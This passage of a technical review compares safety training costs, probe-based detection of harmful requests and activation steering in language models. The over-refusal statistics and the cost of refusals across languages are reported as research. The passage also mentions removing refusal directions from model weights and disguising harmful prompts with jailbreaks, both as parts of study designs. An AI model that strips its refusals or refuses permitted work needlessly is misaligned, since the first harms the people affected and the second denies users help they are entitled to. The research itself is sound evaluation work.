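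In the other study, the pilot on false answers and sycophancy, Canale used one recipe to train Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The pilot also covered risky stated dispositions, such as a wish for power, and the compute needed to correct these grew as model size to the power 0.48. That exponent is well below 1, so correcting them would take a shrinking share of a budget that grows in proportion to model size. The estimated exponent for sycophancy was 0.89, but it was too uncertain to tell whether the true value is above or below 1.

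These runs counted as successful only if the model stayed within 2 points of its original score on MMLU. If ten times the compute raises that score by 10 points, a 2-point drop could be equivalent to losing 37 percent of the pre-training compute, over a hundred times the largest share in the Pythia study. A safety method could pass this check and seem to have almost no downside even though its main downside was lost capability.

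### Whether one number can stand for capability

*Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (Shen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the results of a comparison can depend on the choice of tests. They used several safety methods to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, one that writes out its working before it answers. The simplest method, direct refusal, trains the model on harmful requests paired with a fixed line of reasoning, such as "I should not answer this question!", and a refusal. STAR-1 uses examples in which a stronger model reasons about whether the request is safe, and ThinkSafe gets its reasoning examples by steering a model lightly towards refusal.

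| Method | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | MMLU-Pro | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | Average | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 82.0 | 53.3 | 49.1 | 86.2 | 53.0 | 64.7 | 66.7 |
| Direct refusal | 78.7 | 56.7 | 44.2 | 79.8 | 39.9 | 59.9 | 27.4 |
| STAR-1 | 70.7 | 36.7 | 50.6 | 82.6 | 46.5 | 57.4 | 46.9 |
| ThinkSafe | 83.1 | 50.0 | 47.6 | 82.0 | 49.0 | 62.3 | 31.3 |

On average, direct refusal reduced capability by 4.87 percentage points and STAR-1 reduced it by 7.33. Direct refusal also stopped more attacks. This looks like a clear win for the baseline, because the comparison needs no adjustment for safety when one method is safer and also preserves more capability.

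Direct refusal's capability advantage over STAR-1 depends on one small test, AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems. STAR-1's 16.7-point drop there amounts to five problems. Without AIME, direct refusal loses an average of 6.9 points and STAR-1 loses 5.0, so STAR-1 retains more capability. Direct refusal still stops many more attacks, so choosing between them would then mean trading capability against safety.

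ThinkSafe is better evidence for the more elaborate approach. It allowed slightly more attacks than direct refusal, 31.3 against 27.4 percent, but lost about half as much capability. Both methods are therefore on the Pareto frontier for safety and capability among these three.

Shen and colleagues proposed a rival method of their own, AdvSafe, which allowed only 6.7 percent of attacks and scored 0.4 points above the original model on average. They had more reason to tune AdvSafe well than to tune its competitors, so its lead needs an independent test. This bias matters less when comparing direct refusal with STAR-1, since neither method was theirs. All five capability tests use mathematics, science and general knowledge questions, which seldom resemble harmful requests, so these averages are weak evidence about over-refusal.

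One number can't capture capability in this case, because STAR-1 gained 1.5 points on MMLU-Pro while losing 11.3 on GSM8K. A developer of a mathematics tutor should weigh those changes differently from a developer of a reference tool. An average is useful once its weights fit the intended use. Without such weights, one method has clearly kept more capability than another only if it does at least as well on every test.

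Test scores also leave out changes in a model's judgements. In *Value Alignment Tax*, Chen and Shen (2026) tried to strengthen or weaken one value in a model and measured how far others, such as security and hedonism, shifted with it. They used examples in the prompt to make two models favour power less. The effect on that value was similar, at 0.11 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.12 for GPT-4o-mini, but their index of linked shifts among all the values was 0.09 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.14 for GPT-4o-mini. They count every linked shift as a tax, even a welcome one, so their index measures side effects and can't be subtracted from a capability score.

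### Costs that differ by language

An average over tests can hide differences between skills, and an average over users can hide differences between groups. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, compared the cost of safety training in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. They took four large open models and paired each with an altered copy, made by removing from the weights the direction that produces refusals. Both versions answered harmless prompts that looked risky, and another language model chose the more helpful answer. The cost for a language L is

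cost(L) = P(the altered copy's answer is preferred | L)

Yoon and colleagues then subtracted the penalty in English from the penalty in each of the other five languages. The average difference was +19.3 points for Gemma-3, +10.9 for Qwen2.5, +0.6 for Llama-3.3 and −10.3 for Qwen3. They conclude that non-English users "consistently" face a larger penalty, but that holds clearly for only two of the four models.

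For those two, a "cost" of 50 percent means that the judge had no overall preference. Gemma-3's cost was 17.5 percent in English and about 37 percent in the other languages, so the judge usually preferred the safety-trained model in every language, but by a much smaller margin outside English. This cost measures something different from the alignment tax, so the two can't be added together.

Longer answers explain some of the gap. When the researchers kept only pairs of similar length, it fell to 13.3 points for Gemma-3 and 8.0 for Qwen2.5. On ordinary requests that did not look risky, the gap was 6.2 points for Gemma-3 and disappeared for Qwen2.5, which suggests that most of the difference comes from requests near the boundary between safe and unsafe. Stricter safety does not explain the gap for Gemma-3. The safety-trained version gave unsafe answers to 5.4 percent of harmful prompts in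 English and to between 3.5 and 8.3 percent in the other languages.

Safety training has smaller drawbacks for Qwen3 outside English, which Yoon and colleagues attribute to the training failing to take effect there. Their figures give this explanation limited support, because Qwen3 gave unsafe answers to 6.7 percent of harmful prompts in English and did much worse only in Korean, at 10.2 percent.

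Removing refusals from a finished model may also cause other damage, so the researchers trained two smaller Qwen3 models that differed only in a quarter of their data. For that quarter, one received 20,000 English safety examples and the other received the same number of ordinary examples in several languages. The judge preferred the model without safety data 57.9 percent of the time in English, but only 41.6 percent of the time on average in the other languages tested. This matches the pattern in the larger Qwen3 model. A developer who measures how much safety training worsens answers only in English could overestimate the effect in other languages for one model and underestimate it for another.

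Counting refusals would miss much of this loss. On the main OR-Bench set, safety training raised Gemma-3's refusal rate by 1 percentage point in English and 6 in Korean. Yet the judge preferred the altered copy 7.5 percent of the time in English and 33 percent in Korean. When both versions answered, the most common reason for preferring one was more usable or more complete information.

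## Linear probes against sparse autoencoders for detecting a known concept

An operator who knows what to look for, such as harmful requests, can collect labelled examples and train a detector on them. Researchers can compare an ordinary linear probe with a probe built on a sparse autoencoder (SAE) by training both on the same examples.

### Building the two probes

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, built both kinds for Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. For the ordinary probe, they ran each labelled text through the model and saved the activations h from one layer at the last token, which is a list of about 3,500 numbers. Logistic regression turns the list into a probability that the concept is present:

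p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training fits the weights w and the constant b to the labels, with a penalty on large weights to discourage the probe from memorising the examples. The researchers tried ten penalty strengths, kept the one that did best on validation data (labelled examples held back from training), and measured AUROC on separate test examples. The probe is dense, meaning it can use every number in h.

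The SAE probe starts from the same activations. The SAE's encoder turns h into the list z, which has between 16,000 and a million latents depending on the SAE. For each latent i, the researchers computed how much its average value differs between the two classes:

d_i = |average of z_i over positive examples − average of z_i over negative examples|

They kept the k latents whose average activation differed most between texts with and without the concept, usually 16 or 128, and fitted a logistic regression on those alone. A latent that averages 2.0 on texts about basketball players and 0.3 on other texts has a difference of 1.7, so it ranks above one that averages 5.0 and 4.8, even though the second latent is more active.

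Most of the extra cost comes from training the SAE. In the SAEs used here for Gemma, each latent's value depends only on its own encoder weights, so a finished probe with 16 latents can skip computing the rest. It needs about 16 times the arithmetic of a dense probe, which is still very little. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), training each SAE took about 12 hours on an A100 chip, or $24 at an assumed $2 an hour. Each SAE covered one layer of a small model. The cost grows with the size of the model, the number of layers and the number of failed attempts.

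### Why a sparse probe might cope better with new data

A probe trained on too few examples will fit quirks of individual texts. More data fixes this, but more data of the same kind won't fix a spurious correlation, a pattern that accompanies the concept in the training data but not elsewhere. If every harmless example were a question and every harmful one a command, a probe could score perfectly by detecting question marks, but it would fail on harmful questions.

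Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind hoped SAE probes would be less prone to this. They assumed that harmful intent was a fairly simple combination of concepts such as danger, violence and profanity, and that an SAE would represent each concept with its own latent or small cluster of latents. A probe limited to a few latents would then have to use the most relevant ones, whereas a dense probe can add up thousands of weak cues, including accidental ones.

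### DeepMind's test on harmful intent

The team trained its probes on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B with 4,046 examples, validated them on 1,014 and tested them under distribution shift on 3,850. The harmful training prompts came from the HarmBench test set and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions.

The team made some prompts harder to classify by adding jailbreaks to harmful requests and by turning other harmful texts into harmless tasks, such as asking the model only to count the words. The shifted test used different datasets and different ways of disguising prompts. For example, a probe trained on word-counting tasks was tested on requests to repeat a text in capitals or list synonyms for its key words.

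The dense probe scored an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 on the shifted data. No single SAE latent could fit even the training data properly. Probes with about 20 latents could fit it but did clearly worse than the dense probe on the shifted data, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

The team put far more work into the SAEs than into the dense probe, so extra tuning does not explain the probe's better results. Google had trained its published SAEs on pre-training text, so the team trained new ones on chat transcripts and fine-tuned Google's on chat data in several ways. Both helped, but fine-tuning closed only about half the gap to the dense probe.

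The dense probe scored 0.999, so an SAE probe had no room to beat it. A harder shift might have left more room. *Latent Undertow* (2026) describes retraining several types of probe on 28 datasets at a time and testing each on a 29th. The best type averaged an AUROC of 0.918 on the unseen datasets, compared with 0.998 on familiar data. The paper attributes the drop to the probes learning a mixture of intent and surface features peculiar to each dataset. The drop shows that the DeepMind figure of 0.999 is a poor guide to how a dense probe will do on other new data, but it is not evidence in favour of SAEs, because all of these probes used raw activations.

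### What an SAE discards

Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, ĥ = Dz + b, in place of the activations themselves. Such a probe computes

w·ĥ = (Dᵀw)·z + w·b

This probe takes a weighted sum over all the latents instead of at most 20. If the sparse probes had failed only because they used too few latents, it should have matched the dense probe.

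On familiar test data, the probe on SAE features scored only 0.0018 lower than the probe on raw activations. On the shifted data, it scored 0.048 lower with the original SAE and 0.039 lower with a fine-tuned one. The team concluded that SAEs probably discard information relevant to harmful intent. This is plausible because SAEs are trained to minimise error in reconstructing the activations h. Dropping a direction that contributes little to h adds little error, even if that direction is useful for detecting harm.

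The drop does not prove that ĥ lacks a direction that transfers well. The probes on reconstructions learned only from the familiar data, so they may have found a direction that transfers badly while a better one was still present in ĥ. Training a probe on reconstructions of the shifted data would distinguish these possibilities.

Fine-tuning the SAE closed only about a fifth of this gap, but about half of the gap for sparse probes. It may therefore have worked mainly by concentrating the concept in fewer latents rather than by recovering what the SAE had lost.

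Similar gaps appear in image models. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), a linear classifier on a model's original image representations reached an F1 score (which counts both missed cases and false alarms) of about 0.998. For two types of SAE, the best combinations of latents reached 0.897 and 0.752. This comparison is less controlled than DeepMind's because the two methods had different supervision and the classifier was scored on its own training images.

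Smith and colleagues also considered explanations other than lost information. The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts in a muddled form, which better SAEs might fix. Or it may represent spurious patterns just as well as real ones, in which case sparsity offers no protection against them. Harmful intent also may not be a simple function of a few concepts, since it depends partly on the values of whoever labels the data. If so, even a perfect SAE would give a sparse probe little advantage.

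The encoder may be another weak point, because it must infer which latents are active in a single pass. In experiments on synthetic data, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) found that SAE latents failed to isolate a label when known features appeared in new combinations. Methods that solved for the active features separately on each input had near-perfect AUROC. Using them would fix the problem, but it would add computation to every query and make an already elaborate method more complex.

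### The quiver of arrows

Results from one task on one model can mislead, so Kantamneni and colleagues assembled 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. These ranged from simple ones, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball, to hard ones, such as whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page. They used five baseline methods on the raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on a compressed version of the activations, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. They chose from ten settings for each method.

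A researcher could train a probe on each of the many available SAEs and report only the best test score, which would favour SAEs in the same way as extra tuning attempts. Nobody choosing a detector in practice has the test scores, so this advantage would not carry over.

Kantamneni and colleagues therefore asked whether a practitioner would do better with SAE probes as an extra option. They called this the "quiver of arrows". From a set of methods P, the practitioner picks the one with the highest validation score, and the test score of that method counts as the score of the whole set. The value of SAE probes on a task is then

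gain = test score of (P + SAE probes) − test score of P

Adding an SAE probe to the options can lower the test score. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 on validation and 0.89 on the test, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.88. A practitioner who chooses by validation score picks the SAE probe and scores 0.01 lower on the test than with logistic regression.

When data was plentiful and balanced, an SAE probe scored best in validation on 14 of the 113 tasks, but using SAE probes on those tasks slightly lowered the average test score. The other tasks kept a baseline and their scores did not change, so the whole drop came from those 14.

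The design has small biases in both directions. Adding several SAE probes at once makes it more likely that one scores well on validation by luck and then does worse on the test, which puts SAEs at a disadvantage. The researchers also chose the layer where the baselines performed best. On the other hand, they used test scores on ordinary tasks to decide which SAEs and which values of k to include, which slightly favors the SAEs. These biases do not seem to explain the result, because SAE probes also scored lower on average than logistic regression in a direct comparison without the quiver.

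### Four harder conditions

Dense probes do well with plentiful, clean data, so the researchers made the tasks harder in four ways. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5 to 95 percent, flipped up to half of the training labels, and used different kinds of text for training and testing.

For scarce or unbalanced data, they used the quiver again. Validation data that is mislabelled or unlike the test data is not a sound basis for choosing a probe, so in those two conditions they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of the four conditions, although they scored best on validation data for up to 40 tasks in some settings.

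One of the eight tasks used in the tests with changed text, detecting the phrase "living room", shows how an SAE probe can fail. A latent that seemed to represent mentions of living rooms scored an AUROC of 0.99 on English text, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the test into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. The latent had a sensible label and no obvious spurious correlation, but it represented an English phrase rather than the idea of a living room.

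The researchers also tried removing irrelevant latents. One language model described the top eight latents for a task, another ranked them by relevance, and the researchers dropped the low-ranked ones. On the living-room task, going from eight latents to one raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024. The translation had lowered it by much more, so irrelevant latents were not the main problem.

Among eight SAE architectures published between October 2023 and December 2024, newer ones tended to have slightly higher probe scores, but the trend was not statistically significant.

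Earlier work from Anthropic found that SAE probes had a slight edge in detecting text related to biological weapons. Those probes took each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, whereas most of the probes in the 113-task study used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues pooled latents across tokens in the same way, the share of tasks on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 percent. They then let the baselines use all the tokens too, by adding a probe that learns which tokens to weight most heavily, and the share fell to 8.7 percent.

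AXBENCH points the same way: on 500 concepts, logistic regression and three other simple methods detected the concept better than an SAE did.

### A case where SAE probes won

*Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports the clearest result in the other direction. In 2025, Goodfire worked with the Japanese technology group Rakuten to detect names, addresses, phone numbers and emails in messages to an AI agent. Goodfire couldn't train the detectors on customers' messages for privacy reasons, so it trained them on synthetic text. They then had to work on real messages in English and Japanese.

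In Goodfire's tests, SAE probes caught more of the personal information in real messages than probes on raw activations did. Goodfire tried several classifiers on each kind of input and kept the best, so the advantage didn't come from neglecting the baseline. SAE probes also beat attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token, even after Goodfire tuned the attention probes extensively.

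Goodfire's set-up differs from those of the earlier studies in several ways. The detector had to label individual tokens rather than whole prompts, the SAE had only 8 times as many latents as the model has dimensions (32 times is more common), and the shift from synthetic to real data may have been larger. Language may also matter, since SAE probes did not beat activation probes on English-only data. Goodfire trained its SAE partly on Japanese text, which could have prevented the kind of failure seen with "living room". Goodfire has not established which of these differences explains its result.

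A simpler method is to fine-tune DeBERTa, a text classifier considerably smaller than the model behind the probes. The fine-tuned classifier matched the SAE probe at finding the exact boundaries of each piece of personal information and beat it when a partial match was enough, so it would have been a reasonable choice for this one task.

Goodfire answers that an operator who already runs a model for one probe can add more probes at almost no extra running cost, while each new fine-tuned classifier is another model to run. This is a good argument for probes in general, but it doesn't favor SAE probes over dense ones, which share the running cost in the same way and don't need an SAE. The SAE is justified only if its better accuracy on Rakuten's messages is worth the cost of training it.

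### Whether the latents match real features

The case for sparse probes assumes that latents correspond to concepts the model uses. Researchers can't check this directly on a language model, because nobody has a list of its true concepts. Korznikov and colleagues therefore made artificial activations from known components. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added up about 20 of them to make each sample. They then trained SAEs with exactly 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, settings that matched the data in a way nobody can ensure with a real model.

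In the more realistic version, some features were common and many were rare. Four SAE designs each explained about 71 percent of the variance in the activations, which would normally be considered a decent reconstruction. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. An SAE reduces its error fastest by representing common features, so a concept that is rare in the training text may never get a latent. This fits the DeepMind result, since harmful requests are presumably rare in general web text.

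The exact recovery rates are unlikely to carry over to real models. The artificial features were independent of one another, unlike concepts in real text, and TopK's advantage did not hold in a real model.

For tests on real activations, Korznikov and colleagues built SAEs with part of the network fixed at random values or kept close to them. Freezing the decoder keeps each latent's direction random, while freezing the encoder makes it random which text activates each latent. A soft-frozen decoder lets directions move during training but keeps each at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point (1 would mean no movement). If standard tests measure whether an SAE has learned real features, normal SAEs should easily beat all three versions.

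In the paper's summary figures, the random versions scored 0.87 against 0.90 for how well a language model could predict a latent's activity from a written description of it. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting a concept from one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 for changing one fact in the model without disturbing others. The last two pairs come from the best random version on each test, and the versions did not all do well on the same ones. These are the results for one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B:

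| Version | Variance explained | Detection, one latent | Detection, five latents | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No random version matched the trained SAE on everything. The frozen decoder came close on detection but was far behind on editing. The soft-frozen decoder came close on editing but was far behind on detection, where it trailed by nearly 13 points with five latents. Across the models and layers tested, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-latent detection and 20 of 30 on editing.

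The soft-frozen decoder's directions are also only partly random. If r is a latent's random starting direction and f is a useful direction at right angles to it, training can move the latent to 0.8r + 0.6f, which stays within the limit but has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with f. The tie on editing therefore doesn't show that random directions are as good as learned ones.

SAEs are harder to defend on the detection scores. Guessing would give 0.50, so a frozen decoder at 0.692 achieved most of the trained SAE's gain over chance with one latent. With over 70,000 latents to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance, so a high detection score from a few hand-picked latents is weak evidence that the SAE has found the concept. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs.

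### Finding flaws in the training data

SAEs did help the DeepMind team notice accidental differences between its datasets of harmful and harmless prompts. Early in the project, Smith and colleagues looked at which latents best separated the two, and one of the best was a latent that responded to question marks. The harmful examples were all instructions, while the harmless dataset included questions. The datasets also differed accidentally in formatting, such as in prompts ending with brackets.

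The team removed these differences before comparing the probes. A dense probe trained on the original data would presumably have learned them and done worse on new prompts, so its score of 0.999 is partly due to an SAE. The team doubted that it would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone, unless it had read through the data.

Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler tools can reveal such dataset flaws. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT text, an SAE latent that responded mostly to punctuation separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.82, because the AI text tended to end in a full stop and the human text in a space. They then ran their ordinary logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that punctuation activated it most, so the probe would have revealed the flaw just as well.

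Something similar happened with CoLA, a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. The output of an SAE latent for ungrammatical text often conflicted with the labels, and many of the disputed sentences did look ungrammatical. Logistic regression picked out the same kind of sentence. When three language models labelled 1,000 of the sentences, their majority label differed from the original in 25 percent of cases.

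The SAE kept some advantage in these cases. On the sentences where the vote contradicted the label, the single latent matched the vote much more often than logistic regression did, probably because a single latent has little capacity to fit wrong labels. A list of latents can also expose several flaws, whereas inspecting a dense probe mainly reveals its strongest cue. Websites already publish descriptions of the latents in popular SAEs, so checking them takes little work.

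Another reason this use of SAEs takes few resources is that the flaws are in the data, not in the model under study. A developer can therefore check data meant for a larger model with a published SAE for a small open one, without training any SAEs. For a flaw as plain as the question marks, though, comparing how often each character appears in the two datasets would have taken even fewer resources.

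### Looking for concepts nobody has named

Everything so far except the search for data flaws began with a concept someone had already chosen. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that this is why SAEs keep underperforming. Someone who can name a concept can label examples or write a prompt, and both work well. Those methods are less suited to a question such as which features of a headline make people click on it, where the concept is what someone is trying to find.

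A group that included Movva developed a method for questions such as what makes people click on a headline. It trains a sparse autoencoder on numerical representations of many headlines, selects the latents that best predict clicks, and has a language model describe each one. Each description becomes a hypothesis, for example that headlines about a certain subject attract more readers. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model directly or using older techniques such as topic models, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

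Imperfect latents do less harm when used for generating hypotheses than when used as detectors. Once researchers have drawn a hypothesis from a latent, they can test it by labeling the headlines for that concept without the SAE. If the latent misses half the relevant headlines, a detector built on it misses them too, but the hypothesis may still be right.

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured the cost of this kind of discovery. Two members of the DeepMind team, Smith and Nanda, co-wrote the paper. To find how two collections of text differed, the researchers ran every text through one "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and recorded which of about 61,500 labelled latents became active. They then subtracted each latent's frequency in one collection from its frequency in the other, and a language model summarised the 200 largest differences.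 The baselines gave pairs of texts directly to a language model and asked it to propose differences.

The SAE method found larger differences on average than the baselines, which used 2 to 8 times as many tokens. It found, for example, that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than nine other leading models. The researchers also used it on the training data for Tulu 3, an open model, and found a specially formatted type of maths prompt that made the model write "I hope it is correct" in its answers.

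The SAE method saves more tokens as the number of comparisons grows, because its record of each text can be reused. To compare every pair among ten models, the baselines would have to process each model's answers nine times, while the SAE method would run them through the reader model once. The token counts exclude the SAE's training, which Goodfire had already done.

Jiang and colleagues also tested reliability by hiding ten texts with unusual combinations, such as Croatian full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method recovered the combinations. A language model asked to find correlations succeeded or failed depending on the order of the texts.

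In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), again including Nanda, later tested a better-designed language-model baseline against the SAE method at finding unexpected differences in behaviour between models. The baseline performed about as well and tended to describe differences at a more abstract level. So even for discovery, an SAE doesn't reliably find more than a language model does. The savings that Jiang and colleagues measured were against their own baselines and may not hold against this one. Someone who wants to compare two models once can reasonably start with a language model, while an SAE becomes more attractive when the same texts will be used in many comparisons.

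## Prompts and fine-tuning against activation edits for steering a model

Researchers can also change what a model writes by using a direction in its activations, called a steering vector. Adding the vector at one layer should make the model express a concept, and subtracting it should suppress the concept. A written instruction can do the same, so a steering vector is only worth the extra work if it works better or has some other advantage.

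### Finding a vector and choosing its strength

The simplest steering vector, like the one in the Golden Gate Bridge example, is a difference in means:

w = (1/n₊) Σ h⁺ − (1/n₋) Σ h⁻

Here h⁺ and h⁻ are one layer's activations for tokens in texts with and without the concept, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of tokens. In AXBENCH, Wu and colleagues scaled w to length 1 and added αw to the activations of each token.

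A researcher can also set w to the weights of a linear probe trained with logistic regression to detect the concept. With an SAE, w is the decoder direction of a latent whose description matches the concept.

ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains w to steer. It adds w to the activations while the model processes example answers that contain the concept, and adjusts w to minimise

−Σ log P(yₜ | earlier tokens, h + s·w) + λ Σ aᵢ

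The first term falls as the example answers become more probable. In the second term, aᵢ is h·w for token i, or zero if h·w is negative. The strength s is the average of the k largest aᵢ, and the penalty applies to the rest, which also trains w to pick out the few tokens where the concept is strongest.

The steering strength α matters as much as the direction. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering factors between 0.2 and 5, each multiplied by the largest activation they had seen for the concept. In one example, they used ReFT-r1 to steer an explanation of natural selection towards "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences". At a factor of 0.2, the model gave an ordinary explanation. At 1.0, it described a vibrant meadow and birds with sunset-coloured feathers. At 1.2, it wrote about laughter and picnics and dropped natural selection. With all the vector methods, higher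 factors made answers less relevant to the instruction.

### How AXBENCH charges for damage

Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts at each of two layers in two models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each concept had 72 training examples that expressed it and 72 that didn't. The steered model then answered ten everyday instructions. They used five of these to choose the steering factor and the other five to calculate the reported score.

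GPT-4o-mini judged each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept (c), how closely it related to the instruction (i) and how fluent it was (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3/(1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

If any of the three ratings is zero, the score is zero. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while ratings of 2, 2 and 0 give 0, even though their ordinary average is 1.33. A vector therefore scores zero if it forces a concept into an answer that no longer addresses the question.

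*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) prints several answers with their ratings. When steered with a latent for China, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama with a guide to Beijing. The judge gave the answer 2 for the concept and 1 for fluency but 0 for the instruction, so it scored 0 overall. With a latent for alcohol, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly. That answer scored 1.5 overall.

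### Prompting came first

The table gives averages over both models and both layers, with AUROC for detecting the same concepts.

| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labels | 0.157 | 0.917 |
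| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Bag of words | – | 0.914 |

GPT-4o-mini wrote an instruction for each concept, which the researchers put before the user's question as the prompt. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning, trains two small matrices and adds their product to a weight matrix. LoReFT trains small changes to the activations of the input tokens at four layers. Wu and colleagues group LoReFT with fine-tuning, but it edits activations, so the benchmark does not show that every activation edit is weak. The weak edits mostly used single directions that had not been trained for steering.

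On the 2-billion-parameter model, LoReFT and prompting both averaged about 0.71. On the 9-billion-parameter model, prompting rose to 1.07 and LoReFT only to 0.77, presumably because the larger model follows instructions better. Even prompting scored well under 2. An average of 0.9 could mean that 60 percent of answers scored 1.5 and the rest scored 0.

The concepts came from published descriptions of SAE latents, so the SAE had a latent for every concept in the test. This should have helped the SAE, but only if the descriptions were accurate. A program had written them, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that such descriptions tend to be shallow and that this partly explains the SAE's poor scores.

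The tuning procedure put the vector methods at a disadvantage. To save compute, Wu and colleagues chose training settings for the probe and ReFT-r1 by how well those methods detected concepts, but chose settings for LoRA and LoReFT by how well they steered the model. Prompting had no such settings.

### Why a good detector can steer badly

The probe was nearly the best method for detection but one of the worst for steering. Using labelled examples to choose the SAE latent raised its detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered its steering score.

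The direction that best detects a concept can differ from the direction that adds only that concept. Suppose a model's activations consist of two numbers, where the first is the concept plus an unrelated signal and the second is the unrelated signal alone. The best detector subtracts the second from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). But the concept changes only the first number, so the direction that adds only the concept is (1, 0). Steering along (1, −1) would also lower the unrelated signal, which might carry grammar or the topic of the question.

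Difference in means gives (1, 0) in this example, provided the unrelated signal has the same average in both groups. This is consistent with difference in means having a higher steering score than the probe (0.239 against 0.098) at almost the same AUROC. Jørgensen and Hansen give a similar reason for steering with an SAE's decoder directions rather than its encoder weights.

A direction can be good for detecting a concept merely because it accompanies that concept. Steering with it may still have little effect on the output if later layers hardly use it.

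The high detection scores are also partly due to an easy test. A bag-of-words classifier, which only counts words, scored 0.914. GPT-4o-mini generated the examples containing the concept and Gemma generated most of the others, so a classifier could do well partly by telling the two models' text apart.

### What the methods cost to build and run

Wu and colleagues spent about $0.008 on training examples for each concept, or around $4 for a set of 500. A prompt is cheaper because it needs no examples. At the same prices, having GPT-4o-mini write a 120-token instruction costs about $0.0001.

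Wu and colleagues describe these supervised methods as much cheaper to train than SAEs, but their appendices don't include the cost of training an SAE. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs for single layers of a small model. At the chip price assumed earlier, each SAE cost about $24, which would buy examples for about 3,000 concepts. A trained vector is therefore much cheaper than a new SAE for someone who wants a few known concepts. The comparison changes if a suitable SAE is already available to download or the vectors need a lot of tuning.

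Prompts cost more to run than activation edits because the model processes the extra tokens with every query. They also take up space in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can consider at once. Wu and colleagues paid $0.15 per million input tokens for GPT-4o-mini. At that price, a 100-token instruction adds $15 per million queries. Adding a vector takes a few thousand additions per token, which is negligible beside the billions of operations the model already performs.

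If adding steering to the software that runs the model takes an engineer two weeks and costs $8,000, the savings from dropping a 100-token prompt would cover that cost only after about 530 million queries. For a 2,000-token prompt full of examples, it would take about 27 million. Operators who store the processed prompt and reuse it would need even more queries to break even. Running costs are therefore a weak reason to prefer steering vectors over prompts, except at very large scale.

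An operator can merge a LoRA adapter into the model's weights, after which it adds no computation at inference. However, *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu et al., 2025) points out that merging is impractical when one model serves many users with different adapters. Swapping adapters during use in that case adds computation. A prompt is easier to vary between users because it is only text.

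### A partial defence of SAEs

Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that SAEs had done badly in AXBENCH because of poor descriptions and poorly chosen latents. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag posts by topic, such as "baseball". For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which the latent was active, and looked for tags that this share predicted well. They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, then kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs.

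On Gemma-2-9B, steering with latents from several forums worked about as well as LoRA had in AXBENCH, where LoRA scored about 0.6 on that model. The method also worked at a layer not used for tuning, but it did not work well on Llama-3.1-8B with a different set of SAEs.

Prompting still did better. Answers steered with SAE latents expressed the intended concepts almost as well as prompted answers did, so most of the gap came from their being less fluent or less relevant. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with latents as "controlled damage" and think it is more useful for research than for products. They also suggest that prompting is an unfair baseline, because developers trained the model to follow instructions. This doesn't matter to an operator, since someone has already paid for that training.

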